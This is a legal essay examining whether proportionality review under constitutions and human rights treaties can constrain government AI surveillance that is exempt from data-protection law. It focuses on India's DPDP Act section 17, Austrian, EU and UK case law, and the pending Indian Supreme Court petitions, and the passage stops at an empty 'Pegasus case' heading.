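# Can proportionality review constrain government AI that is exempt from data-protection law?

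## What a data-law exemption removes and what proportionality review asks

Proportionality review is the test that courts in India, Europe and many other places apply when a government intrudes on a protected right such as privacy. The judge asks whether the intrusion has a basis in law, whether it serves a proper aim, and whether the harm to people outweighs the value of that aim. Data-protection law is ordinary legislation that sets duties for handling personal data, such as notice and deletion, and usually has a regulator to enforce them. A person who objects to a government database would normally start with that legislation, but many data-protection statutes exempt an agency, a purpose or a kind of processing from some or all of the duties. The exemptions usually benefit security agencies and police forces, which also use AI to match faces, search intercepted messages and link records.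 Once an exemption applies, a court may have only the constitution or a human rights treaty to apply.

India is the clearest example. Section 17(2)(a) of its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body's handling of personal data from the Act by naming the body in an official notice, on grounds such as state security or public order. Suppose that in the summer of 2027, once the section is in force, the government names an intelligence agency. The agency runs an AI system that searches phone records, travel bookings and camera footage for people whose movements resemble those of known suspects, and the system flags a schoolteacher in Pune. The Act does not require the agency to tell her, check that her records are accurate or ever delete them. The regulator cannot take her complaint because, as the law firm Economic Laws Practice (2026) notes,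 the agency has no duties under the Act that it could breach. She can still petition the Supreme Court under Article 32 of the Constitution, or a High Court under Article 226, and argue that the agency violated her right to privacy.

### What ordinary data law supplies

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) sets out the ordinary duties in sections 5 to 8. A body that asks for someone's consent must give notice of the data it wants and the purpose, and may use only the data needed for that purpose. It must secure the data, report leaks, and erase the data when the purpose ends. If it will use the data to make a decision about the person, it must also keep them accurate. Sections 11 to 13 give the person rights to a summary of the data and a list of who has received them, to correction and erasure, and to a grievance procedure. After using that procedure, the person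 can go to the Data Protection Board, the regulator, which can investigate and fine.

An exemption removes less than this list suggests, because some of these duties would not bind the state anyway. The notice duty applies to requests for consent, and the right of access covers data that the person consented to hand over. Section 7 lets the state process data without consent to perform any function under any law, or in the interest of state security, and section 17(4) frees every state body from the duty to erase. So even without an exemption, an Indian intelligence agency would owe the schoolteacher no notice and could refuse her request for access. In practice, the government's exemption notice removes the accuracy duty, the security duty, the duty to report leaks, the grievance procedure and the regulator's oversight. For software that ranks people by suspicion, the accuracy duty is probably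 the biggest loss, since no other duty concerns whether the data behind her flag were correct.

An Austrian decision of 22 July 2026, published by the legal database JUSLINE (2026), shows what the same kind of duties can do when they bind the police. On 27 March 2023 officers arrested a man at a demonstration against a gas industry conference in Vienna. He did not identify himself, so they photographed his face. On 5 April they ran the photograph through FaceVACS-DBScan, a commercial face-matching program, against the police's central file of identification pictures. The digital rights group epicenter.works, which brought his complaint, reports in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that the file holds more than 600,000 faces. The program ranked a picture of the man first, with a score of 91.15%. Police made him a suspect and questioned him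 that June, and in February 2024 prosecutors dropped the case. He learned of the face match only in April 2024, when the police answered his request for access to his data.

The data protection authority upheld his complaint. Austrian law, following Article 10 of the EU's police data directive, permits the police to identify people from biometric data only when this is strictly necessary, authorised by law and subject to effective safeguards for the people concerned. The police relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which allows them to process the data in their central file. The authority read that section as a general permission without special limits on access, procedural guarantees or conditions for automated comparison. When the police answered that they had taken their own measures, the authority replied that the safeguards must be in the statute. It also gave little weight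 to explanatory notes in which the drafters had mentioned automated matching, partly because the legislature had since replaced the words "use and compare" with the vaguer "process".

epicenter.works draws a wide conclusion from this: every police face match since 2020 that relied only on the same law lacked a valid basis. The reasoning does seem to carry over, since section 75 is no more specific for anyone else, but the authority ruled on one comparison on one day.

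If the same man's photograph were run through this kind of software in a criminal investigation in Delhi in 2028, section 17(1)(c) of the Indian Act would take away his rights under sections 11 to 13. He could not request access to his data, so he might never learn of the match, and the Board could hear him only if the police had failed to keep his data secure. The Austrian case depended on an access request and a regulator that could hear a complaint about how his data was used, and the Indian exemption removes both.

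### How far the exemptions reach

The main exemptions differ in what sets them off and in how much survives.

| Exemption | What it covers | What falls away | What still applies | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, section 17(1)(c) | Processing in the interest of preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting an offence or other breach of law | Most duties, all individual rights, limits on transfers abroad | Responsibility for compliance, data security | 13 May 2027 |
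| India, section 17(2)(a) | State bodies that the central government names | The whole Act | Nothing in the Act | 13 May 2027 |
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 2(2) | Activities outside EU law, chiefly national security; also police work | The whole regulation | For police, a separate directive; for security agencies, national law | 25 May 2018 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The whole AI Act | Nothing in the Act | 2 February 2025 |
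| UK, Data Protection Act 2018, section 110 | Intelligence services' processing, where national security requires the exemption | Most principles and rights, most of the regulator's powers | Lawfulness, data security, an appeal against a minister's certificate | 25 May 2018 |

Section 17(1)(c) is worded more loosely than the neighbouring clauses on courts and legal claims, which cover only processing that is "necessary". It covers any processing "in the interest of" law enforcement, including for the breach of any law at all. It is not limited to the state, so a private company could invoke it, and no official has to sign anything. Two duties survive. One is to keep data secure, and the other makes a body answerable for complying with the rest of the Act, hardly any of which still applies. The duty to report a leak does not survive, so a police force that lost a million face images would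 have no obligation under the Act to tell anyone.

Section 17(2)(a) requires the government to issue a notice, but the notice could contain little more than the agency's name. The section does not require reasons, a time limit, a list of the processing covered or substitute safeguards. Economic Laws Practice adds that the Act requires the government to lay its rules and some of its notifications before Parliament, but not these notices. The exemption also covers the central government's own processing of data the agency passes on, so the Act also does not apply when a ministry feeds an agency's list of names into its own software.

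Section 17(2)(b) also exempts processing necessary for research or statistics, provided that the data is not used to make a decision about a particular person and the processing meets standards in the rules. An agency could plausibly train a model under this exemption and lose it only when it used the model to make a decision about a particular person. Section 17(5) gives the government five years in which it can declare that any provision does not apply to any body it chooses. The five years run from the day Section 17(5) takes effect, so the power would last until May 2032.

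These Indian exemptions are not yet in force, and neither are the duties they lift. The provisions that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025, with most of the others due eighteen months later. The accompanying Rules follow a matching timetable, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 1. Short title and commencement* (2025). The rules on the Board took effect at once, with Rule 4 on consent managers (registered go-betweens who handle people's consents) following after a year and the rest, including Rule 23 on government demands for data, after eighteen months. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) reported that consent manager registration had opened while the Board still had no members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not settled the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan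 Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

Section 44(3) of the Act took effect early, in November 2025, and allows public authorities to refuse any request under the Right to Information Act that concerns personal information. Section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act still permits disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm, although the authority that holds the file makes the initial decision. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, therefore slightly overstates the effect in writing that section 44(3) closed citizens' route to discovering what information the state holds on them.

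Anandan contrasts the Indian text with the European rules, and the contrast is fair for policing. Article 23 of the GDPR lets governments restrict privacy rights only through a legislative measure that is necessary and proportionate and that specifies purposes, categories of data and safeguards. A separate directive covers the police and requires purpose limits, logging and an independent supervisor, which is why the man in Vienna had somewhere to take his complaint. Europe seems less different from India on intelligence agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the GDPR does not cover a spy agency's own processing. Such an agency is about as far outside EU data law as an agency on the Indian government's list will be outside the Indian Act. Other instruments fill part of the gap. Convention 108+ is the modernised data-protection treaty of the Council of Europe,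 the 46-state body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. Under it, states must keep security exceptions necessary and proportionate and subject national security processing to independent and effective review.

The AI Act's national-security exemption applies to systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, even if a private contractor runs them. A system that an interior ministry uses both to track foreign agents and to investigate burglaries remains subject to the Act.

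The British exemption, in section 110 of the statute, applies only where national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that it does. Mathew's account in *When the State Forgets to Forget*, a student essay comparing the British and Indian exemptions, differs slightly in describing the certificate as something an agency must obtain. Anyone directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash it if the minister had no reasonable grounds. Mathew rightly sees this appeal as a serious advantage over India, where the Act provides none, though it is less useful to people who don't know that a certificate affects them.

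### The stages of the test

A court must first find an interference, meaning any act by the state that touches a protected right and so needs justification. Proportionality review then has five stages. A town-run swimming pool might, for example, put a camera in its changing room because of thefts.

1. Legality: does the measure rest on a law that is public and clear enough to prevent arbitrary use? A manager who installs the camera on a whim, with no published rule behind it, fails here.
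2. Legitimate aim: is the purpose a proper one? Catching thieves is, and finding out which swimmers complain about the staff is not.
3. Suitability: does the measure actually serve the aim? A camera that points at the ceiling catches nobody.
4. Necessity: would something less intrusive serve the aim as well? If better locks would stop the thefts, the camera has to go.
5. Balance: does the gain outweigh the harm to the right? Even if only a camera would work, filming people as they undress is a high price for a few stolen watches.

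The state has to pass every stage, and courts number and word them differently.

India's proportionality test comes from *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017). K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and the government replied that the Constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. Nine Supreme Court judges considered only that question and held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, as part of the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21. The judges wrote six opinions, and commentators take different tests from them. Economic Laws Practice lists legality, legitimate aim and proportionality. Mathew's version includes procedural safeguards against abuse, which Justice Kaul's opinion spelled out as a requirement. Whether safeguards are a separate stage matters a good deal for an exempt agency, because the exemption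 removes safeguards.

The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 8 of the Convention, under which an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society". A statute alone does not meet the first requirement. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the case law, the law must be accessible and precise enough for people to foresee its consequences, and a law on secret surveillance must make clear in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may use it. On necessity, the court gives governments a wide margin of appreciation, its term for discretion, in choosing how to protect national security, but requires adequate and effective guarantees against abuse.

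The Court of Justice of the European Union uses a stricter formula. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies retain records of everyone's communications, and held that limits on data protection must go no further than is "strictly necessary". The Strasbourg court has used the same words about secret surveillance, so the two courts differ more in how much discretion they leave the state than in their wording. The Court of Justice can apply its formula only where EU law applies, so the national security exclusion again limits its review.

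British courts mostly follow *Bank Mellat* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that had cut an Iranian bank off from the London markets over alleged links to nuclear proliferation. Lord Reed's four questions in that case are the standard test: whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would do without "unacceptably compromising" the aim, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. The third question allows for an alternative that is somewhat less effective. Suppose an AI search finds 100 genuine suspects and a narrower one finds 90. If the alternative had to work just as well, the state would win on this question, but under *Bank Mellat* a judge can ask whether missing the other ten is an unacceptable loss. Under the fourth question, the benefit counts only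 to the extent that the measure contributes to the aim, so a system's error rate is relevant to both the second and fourth questions.

Legality and proportionality are separate tests, and a government can pass just one of them. In Vienna, the data protection authority broadly accepted that a police face match had been necessary, since it was highly relevant and milder means would not have identified the man. The police still lost because no statute set the safeguards.

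The outcome may be different for the Indian exemption. Economic Laws Practice expects section 17(2)(a) to survive on legality and legitimate aim, because Parliament enacted it and the listed grounds are proper. It expects the provision to be most exposed on proportionality. Section 17(1) already contains a narrower exemption that keeps the duty of data security, so the government would have to explain why an agency's work requires it to be free of that duty. At the balancing stage, a court would have nothing to weigh if the notice contained only an agency's name. The analysis is persuasive, but it treats legality as a question of whether a valid statute exists. A judge at the European Court of Human Rights would probably stop at legality, because a power with no limits or safeguards is itself a defect in the law. A claimant would be much better off winning on legality, because she can argue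 it from the published text without evidence of what the secret system does.

Challenging the exemption, as petitioners have already done in the Supreme Court, is also different from challenging the surveillance. Section 17(2)(a) removes duties but does not authorise an agency to collect or search anything. In the schoolteacher's case, the agency would still have to show the court some other law that permits it to run her records through its software.

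### Why Aadhaar and bulk interception are the best evidence

The Austrian decision rested entirely on a data-protection statute, so it cannot show how much a court can do for someone in her position. Cases decided without such a statute are better evidence. When India's Supreme Court ruled on Aadhaar in 2018, the country had no comprehensive data-protection statute. It enacted one only in 2023, after nearly a decade of failed attempts according to *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026). Until then, Mathew notes, the rules on digital privacy came mainly from the Information Technology Act 2000. The Aadhaar scheme's own statute contained some data rules, but the judges had to turn to the Constitution for a general standard.

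The European Court of Human Rights gave its two leading judgments on bulk interception on 25 May 2021, in cases against Britain and Sweden. Bulk interception is the mass collection of communications from cables or networks with no named suspect at the start. Britain had an ordinary data-protection statute in the relevant years, the Data Protection Act 1998, but ministers could sign certificates that exempted the intelligence agencies from much of it. Sweden is a less clear example of an exemption, because its signals intelligence agency worked under its own data-processing statute and the national data protection authority kept a supervisory role. In the Swedish case, the court was therefore reviewing a system that already had some of the controls an exemption usually removes.

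## Finding a higher law that still binds an exempt agency

An exemption in a statute frees an agency from that statute only. Section 17(2) of India's data-protection Act provides that "the provisions of this Act shall not apply" to the agencies the government names. An ordinary law could not also exempt them from fundamental rights, because Article 13 of the Constitution voids a law to the extent that it conflicts with those rights. The privacy right in *Puttaswamy* therefore binds an exempt agency as much as any other part of the state.

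The schoolteacher in Pune still has to tell the court which higher law she relies on, and show that it covers both her and what the agency did. This is fairly easy in India because Article 21 protects every person against the state, including foreigners, though only citizens have the freedom of speech in Article 19. It is harder for a claimant in Paris or Stockholm, who may be able to choose between a national constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Charter often does not apply to intelligence agencies.

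### Attacking the exemption or attacking the programme

The schoolteacher could ask the court to strike down the exemption, so that the duties in the Act apply to the agency again. Or she could leave the exemption alone and ask the court to hold that the agency's search of her phone records, travel bookings and camera footage violated her right to privacy.

A challenge to the exemption needs hardly any evidence, because the text is public, and Indian courts let campaigners bring such cases on the public's behalf. A win would help everyone in the agency's files. But judges hesitate to strike down legislation, particularly when nobody can yet show them how the government has used it. A win against section 17(2)(a) would also restore only the few duties that ordinarily bind the state, and the agency could go on running its software.

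In 2021 the Open Rights Group and the3million, a migrants' group, won a challenge to an exemption in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018. The exemption let the Home Office refuse people access to their own files where disclosure would harm "effective immigration control". The Court of Appeal held it unlawful because it lacked the specific safeguards that Article 23 of the GDPR requires. The claimants did not have to show that an official had misused it. But the GDPR, which still outranked the British statute at the time, does not cover intelligence agencies, so a claimant challenging a security exemption needs a constitution or a human rights treaty.

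A legal challenge to the programme gives the judge facts, such as how many people the software searches and how often it flags the wrong ones. A court can hardly assess suitability or necessity without them. The court can also order the agency to stop the programme or delete the data it holds. But the claimant must know about the programme, and a win applies only to that programme.

In *Frank Vitus* (2024), India's Supreme Court considered a bail condition that required a man accused of a drugs offence to drop a pin on Google Maps for the investigating officer. The Court held that a bail condition that lets the police follow an accused person's every movement violates Article 21. It also learned from Google that a pin shows only a place the user has chosen and does not allow live tracking, so the condition did not do what the police wanted. JURIST's *Unconstitutional movement tracking* (2024)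 argues that this ruling clashes with the Act, which it reads as providing for the collection of personal data to fight crime. The clash seems too small to matter in practice, since section 17(1)(c) does not authorise any tracking. The judges decided the case on the Constitution, and could have done so even if the exemption had been in force.

### The Indian petitions against section 17

The petitioners now before the Supreme Court are challenging the exemption. Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information campaigner, filed the lead petition, *Venkatesh Nayak v Union of India*, on 2 February 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). He asks the court to declare five sections of the Act and two of its rules unconstitutional for violating the rights to equality before the law (Article 14), free speech (Article 19(1)(a))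 and life and liberty (Article 21).

| Provision | What it does | Nayak's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 17(1)(c) | Lifts most duties for law enforcement | No independent review |
| Section 17(2) | Exempts named agencies, and research | No safeguards |
| Section 33(1) | Allows fines for "significant" breaches | The Act does not define "significant" |
| Section 36 | Lets the government demand information from companies | No limits and no appeal |
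| Section 44(3) | Lets authorities withhold personal information from right-to-information requests | No public-interest test in the clause |
| Rule 17 | Sets up the committees that select the Board's members | The government dominates them |
| Rule 23(2) | Lets the government forbid a company to tell people about a demand | No hearing or review |

Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the argument on section 17. The argument is that the exemptions fail the safeguards part of the proportionality test because they let state and private bodies collect, keep, process and share data without objective scrutiny or any mechanism for review. Nayak relies on a five-part version of the test in which safeguards are a separate requirement, so he could win on safeguards even if he lost on every other part.

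For this requirement he cites *Gujarat Mazdoor Sabha* (2020), which is relevant because the Supreme Court struck down a government's exemption from a protective statute. During the pandemic, the state of Gujarat used a power meant for public emergencies to exempt factories from the statutory limits on working hours. The court quashed the orders but left the power itself in place. The nearest equivalent would be a challenge to the notice that names a particular agency, and the government cannot issue an effective one until section 17 takes effect in May 2027.

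The government had not yet filed its reply when the court heard the case in August. An obvious defence is that other laws contain the safeguards, since India's interception rules already require a senior official's order and a review committee. That would be a fair answer for phone tapping but a weak one for software that searches records the state already holds, because the interception rules govern the collection of messages, not the later analysis of databases.

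The early timing could also count against Nayak, because the exemptions have not harmed anyone yet. According to Counterview's *How a four-word clause in India's data protection law may have silenced* (2026), he answers that preventive intervention is imperative because the exemptions will soon take effect.

Several other petitions have joined his. The Reporters' Collective, a journalists' group, and the National Campaign for People's Right to Information filed theirs at about the same time. The journalist Geeta Seshu and the Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in), a digital rights group, filed a broader one, and on 12 March the court issued notice, formally asking the government to respond. Seshu and SFLC.in challenge section 17(2)(a) directly, and BW Legal World (2026) quotes their complaint that it lets the state process personal data "in a legal vacuum". They ask the court to strike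 the provisions down or to read them down, which means interpreting them narrowly enough to be constitutional. The court could, for example, read section 17(2)(a) as exempting an agency only where its security work makes this necessary.

Section 36 may matter more to the schoolteacher than section 17. It lets the government require a phone company to provide information about her, and if disclosure could harm national security, Rule 23(2) lets the government forbid the company to tell her. The petitioners go slightly too far in saying that section 36 has no stated purpose, because it covers only demands "for the purposes of this Act". A court could read those words as limiting it to the enforcement of data protection, but the Rules suggest a wider reading. Their Seventh Schedule lists the state's own use of personal data for national security among the purposes, and lets the head of an agency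 named under section 17(2)(a) designate the officer who makes the demand. An exempt agency could therefore use section 36 to obtain the records its AI system searches. If the court limited section 36, it could cut off some of that data, which striking down the exemption would not do.

The court has not moved quickly. On 16 February 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant and two colleagues issued notice but refused to suspend the Act in the meantime. India TV's *Supreme Court issues notice to Centre on pleas challenging certain provisions* (2026) quotes the bench as saying that "it will not thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" by an interim order. They also referred the case to a larger bench, but three judges heard it again on 7 August. Article 145(3) of the Constitution requires at least five judges to decide a substantial question of constitutional interpretation. The government's lawyer promised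 a reply within two weeks, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act*.

On 27 October the same three judges issued notice on a petition by the Digital News Publishers Association, whose 21 members include companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups. The Chief Justice told its lawyers, "No stay without hearing other side" (Roy and Chatterjee 2026, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*). The court listed all the cases for 17 November. The press does not appear to have reported any argument on that date, and the court had not ruled on any of the provisions by early December.

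Surveillance has had a small part in the hearings so far. In August, Vrinda Grover and Prashant Bhushan argued about the right to information, and Nisha Bhambhani about the effect on investigative reporting. Bhushan's examples were criminal charges against officials and ration card details, which authorities could now withhold as personal. None of the reports of that day describes any argument on section 17. Commentators have also given section 17 less attention. Fox Mandal lists eight grounds against the right-to-information amendment and gives section 17 a single paragraph. The *Case Brief* from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, covers only the research clause of section 17(2) and omits the clause on named agencies.

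This is understandable, because the right-to-information amendment already affects the petitioners, most of whom are journalists and transparency campaigners, while section 17 is not yet in force. But it means the judges may decide the case without having thought much about intelligence agencies. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that Justice Bagchi asked in August whether the legislation had to adopt "a proportionate approach", though his question was about a ban on disclosing personal information to the public.

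The hearings on disclosure could still help the surveillance argument indirectly. To defend the amendment, the government will probably have to argue that privacy is important enough to outweigh the public's right to know. Its lawyers would then find it awkward to argue that privacy requires no safeguards when an intelligence agency holds the data.

### When EU law applies to security work

In Europe, an order like one under section 36 would come before a different court. On 6 October 2020, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice rejected governments' long-held view that the EU's national security exclusion put everything they did for that purpose outside EU law.

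*Privacy International* was brought by the British campaign group of that name. Ministers had used an old telecoms statute to direct phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies their customers' traffic and location data in bulk. Traffic data record who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not the content. The agencies pooled the data and searched them for unknown threats.

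The dispute over scope concerned two articles of the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications. Article 1(3) excludes state activities concerning security. Article 15(1) allows states to restrict the confidentiality of communications for reasons that include national security, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Britain and other governments argued that the exclusion applied. The court replied that Article 15(1) would be pointless if every security measure were already outside the directive. It held that the directive applies when a state orders a company to retain data or hand them over, because the company is then processing the data. When a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on a company, only national law and the European Convention apply, plus the EU's police directive if police are involved.

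When the directive applies, the Charter and the strict necessity test from *Digital Rights Ireland* apply too. The British scheme failed that test, and the court held that EU law forbids the general and indiscriminate transmission of traffic and location data to intelligence agencies, even to protect national security.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case brought by French digital rights groups and joined with a Belgian one, the court was more lenient about data that stay with the companies. A government may order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data if it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, but the government can renew it while the threat persists. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards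 are in place. To fight serious crime, the court allowed only narrower measures, such as retention limited to certain groups of people or places.

The French law also let the government make companies run automated analysis on their networks to find patterns of communication that might reveal terrorists. Under such a law, a government might order phone companies to scan their customers' traffic data for patterns resembling those of past attackers, and the software might flag a teacher in Lyon. The conditions the court attached to this power come closer than anything else in European case law to a set of constitutional rules for software that scores people for suspicion.

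The government must face the same kind of serious threat that general retention requires, the scan must be limited in time, and an independent body must be able to review it. The patterns must be specific and reliable enough to pick out people who could reasonably fall under suspicion of terrorist offences. They must not discriminate, and they cannot rest on ethnicity, religion, political opinion or similar traits alone. Because such software makes mistakes, a human must re-examine the teacher's case individually before the authorities take any measure against her. The authorities must regularly check that the patterns and databases remain reliable and up to date. If they identify her to look at her more closely, they must tell her once doing so would no longer endanger their work.

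The duty to tell her is a large improvement on Indian law, under which Rule 23(2) could keep her phone company silent indefinitely. The reliability condition is harder to use. The court gave no error rate at which a pattern stops being reliable, so a government could call its software reliable and leave the reviewing body to decide whether it is. The threat condition also leaves governments a lot of discretion, as France's highest administrative court showed a few months later when it found the condition met.

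The distinction between a company's processing and the state's own work does not always match how intrusive each is. An agency that taps a cable itself may read the content of messages and stay outside EU law, while one that asks a company for call records comes within it. Governments might therefore prefer to collect data directly, but many taps depend on a company's cooperation. Swedish law, for example, requires cable operators to route cross-border traffic to points where the signals intelligence agency can collect it, which looks much like a duty imposed on a company.

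| What the state does for national security | EU Charter | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Orders companies to retain everyone's traffic data | Applies | Applies |
| Orders companies to scan data or hand them over | Applies | Applies |
| Intercepts communications itself, with no duty on a company | Does not apply | Applies |
| Runs its own software on data it intercepted itself | Does not apply | Applies |

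The last row matters most for AI. The conditions in *La Quadrature du Net* do not bind an agency that trains and runs a model in-house on communications it intercepted itself. A British claimant cannot rely on the Charter in any of these situations, because British courts stopped applying it at the end of 2020.

### The European Convention and the AI treaty

The European Convention has no general exception for national security. Article 8(2) lists national security among the aims that can justify an interference with private life, so a government that invokes it meets only the legitimate-aim requirement and must still meet the others. Under Article 15, a state can suspend some rights, including privacy, in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But it must notify the Council of Europe, and the measures must go no further than the emergency strictly requires.

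The Convention covers everyone within a state's jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. In *Wieder and Guarnieri* (2023), the Strasbourg court held that this includes people abroad whose communications British agencies intercept and search in Britain. British judges apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. If an Act of Parliament itself violates the Convention, they can only declare it incompatible, and the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it.

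In May 2024 the Council of Europe also adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A separate clause excludes national defence altogether. The security exemption is wider than the one in the EU's AI Act, which covers only systems used exclusively for security. A claimant flagged by an intelligence agency's software therefore could not count on the treaty's provisions on documentation, remedies and risk assessment. She would keep her claim under Article 8 of the European Convention, because the exemption rests on the understanding that states will continue to meet their existing human rights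 obligations.

US constitutional law has no general proportionality test. An American claimant would usually argue that the surveillance was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Courts mainly ask whether there was a search and whether the government needed a warrant.

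## Getting a secret programme before a court

The schoolteacher in Pune would probably never learn that software had flagged her. She might notice that airport staff search her bag every time she flies, or that her passport renewal has stalled, but either could have an innocent explanation. If she sued, the government could answer that she has no proof of surveillance, and any proof would be in the agency's own files. A programme can stay out of court for years this way. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, began collecting communications data in bulk in 2001 under the telecoms statute at issue in *Privacy International*, and ministers admitted it only in November 2015.

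Two rules can defeat a challenge to a secret programme. The standing rule determines who may bring a case, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the facts stay unknown.

### Suing without proof of surveillance

The Strasbourg court relaxed its standing rule in *Klass v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers challenged a law on secret surveillance without claiming that anyone had tapped their phones. The court accepted that the mere existence of such a law could make a person a victim, since secrecy would otherwise put the surveillance beyond challenge. The lawyers lost because the judges found the German controls adequate.

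In later cases the European Court of Human Rights sometimes applied a stricter test. Inforrm (2015), a media law blog, describes two lines of decisions. One required a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services had intercepted the applicant's communications, while the other, from *Klass*, accepted the threat posed by a secret surveillance system as enough. *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010) began to reconcile them by considering the remedies available in the applicant's own country. The court settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, a magazine editor, objected to rules that made mobile operators install equipment giving the security service direct access to calls. Russian courts had dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls.

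The European Court of Human Rights' registry summarises the resulting test in its guide *Surveillance measures* (2025). The applicant must fall within the scope of the surveillance law, for instance because it covers every user of a phone network. If his country's remedies are ineffective, the threat of surveillance is itself an interference and he need not show any personal risk. If they are effective, he must also show that his own situation puts him potentially at risk, as an opposition journalist's might. Zakharov did not have to show personal risk, because Russia did not notify people of surveillance and its courts heard only those who already had proof of it. In 2021 a Swedish public-interest law firm got its challenge to bulk interception heard on the same basis.

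So the fewer remedies a state offers, the easier it is to sue. India has no notification duty and no specialist tribunal, so the schoolteacher would easily meet the test if India belonged to the Council of Europe. But Strasbourg judges examine the legislation in the abstract in such cases, so they would learn little about whether the software is accurate, and she would not find out whether it had flagged her.

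In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to hear a very similar complaint. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause against each target. They said the government was likely to be monitoring their clients and sources. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and counted five uncertain steps before the claimants would be harmed. The government would have to target their contacts, choose section 702 over its other powers, get approval from the special surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and capture the claimants' own conversations. Some claimants said they would now have to travel abroad to talk in person, but the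 majority replied that they could not manufacture standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

The claimants also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. The Court said this was no reason to find standing and that judges could still review the law in other ways, such as when prosecutors notified a defendant that they would use section 702 evidence. That safeguard was weaker than it seemed, since prosecutors first gave such notice in October 2013, eight months after the judgment.

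In June 2013 newspapers published a secret court order, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The leak gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, the proof that *Clapper* had demanded. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that the ACLU had standing and held that Congress had never authorised the programme. The Strasbourg rule seems much better suited to secret programmes, because under the American one, the better a government keeps its secret, the more likely it is to avoid review.

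### A tribunal that can read the files

Britain sends these complaints to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which Parliament created in 2000. Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain without evidence, and officials must give the tribunal any documents it requests. The tribunal can sit without the claimant and rely on material she never sees. The agencies "neither confirm nor deny" what they do, so the tribunal often decides legal questions on assumed facts, with both sides arguing in open court about whether the programme would be lawful if it existed. The tribunal then checks the files in private. A claimant who loses hears only that there was "no determination" in her favour, which may mean that nobody watched her or that someone watched her lawfully. Malcolm Kennedy received that answer, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the procedure.

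Amnesty International has challenged secret surveillance in both the United States and Britain. Its American branch lost in *Clapper* because it could not prove interception. In 2015, after checking GCHQ's records, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal told Amnesty that the agency had kept its emails for longer than the agency's own rules allowed. Amnesty could not have found this out any other way. But the tribunal had first ruled against the intelligence agencies only that February, almost fifteen years after its creation, in litigation prompted by Snowden's documents.

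### Silence by order in India

No Indian statute requires the government to tell people that it has watched them, even after the surveillance ends. From May 2027 the government could make it even harder for the schoolteacher to find out, by demanding her records from her phone company under section 36 of the data-protection Act and using Rule 23(2) to bar the company from telling her. Section 11(2) of the Act already removes her right to learn that a company has shared her data with the authorities to investigate an offence, but it leaves the company free to tell her.

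In *Surveillance Backdoors and the Data Protection Regime in India*, Johar analyses the draft of this rule, then numbered 22, and points out that the older interception laws require conditions such as a public emergency and an order from a senior official, while section 36 requires neither. Only the company would know enough to object in court, and it would have to sue the government that regulates it. Some companies publish the number of government data requests they receive, and Johar cites Meta's figures, in which more than a quarter of requests worldwide came from India. It is unclear whether an order under Rule 23(2) could stop a company from including a demand in its total.

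Even the service provider may not know about the surveillance. An opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes India's Central Monitoring System as letting the government monitor calls and internet traffic without the provider's authorisation. Zakharov complained of much the same arrangement in Russia.

### The Pegasus case

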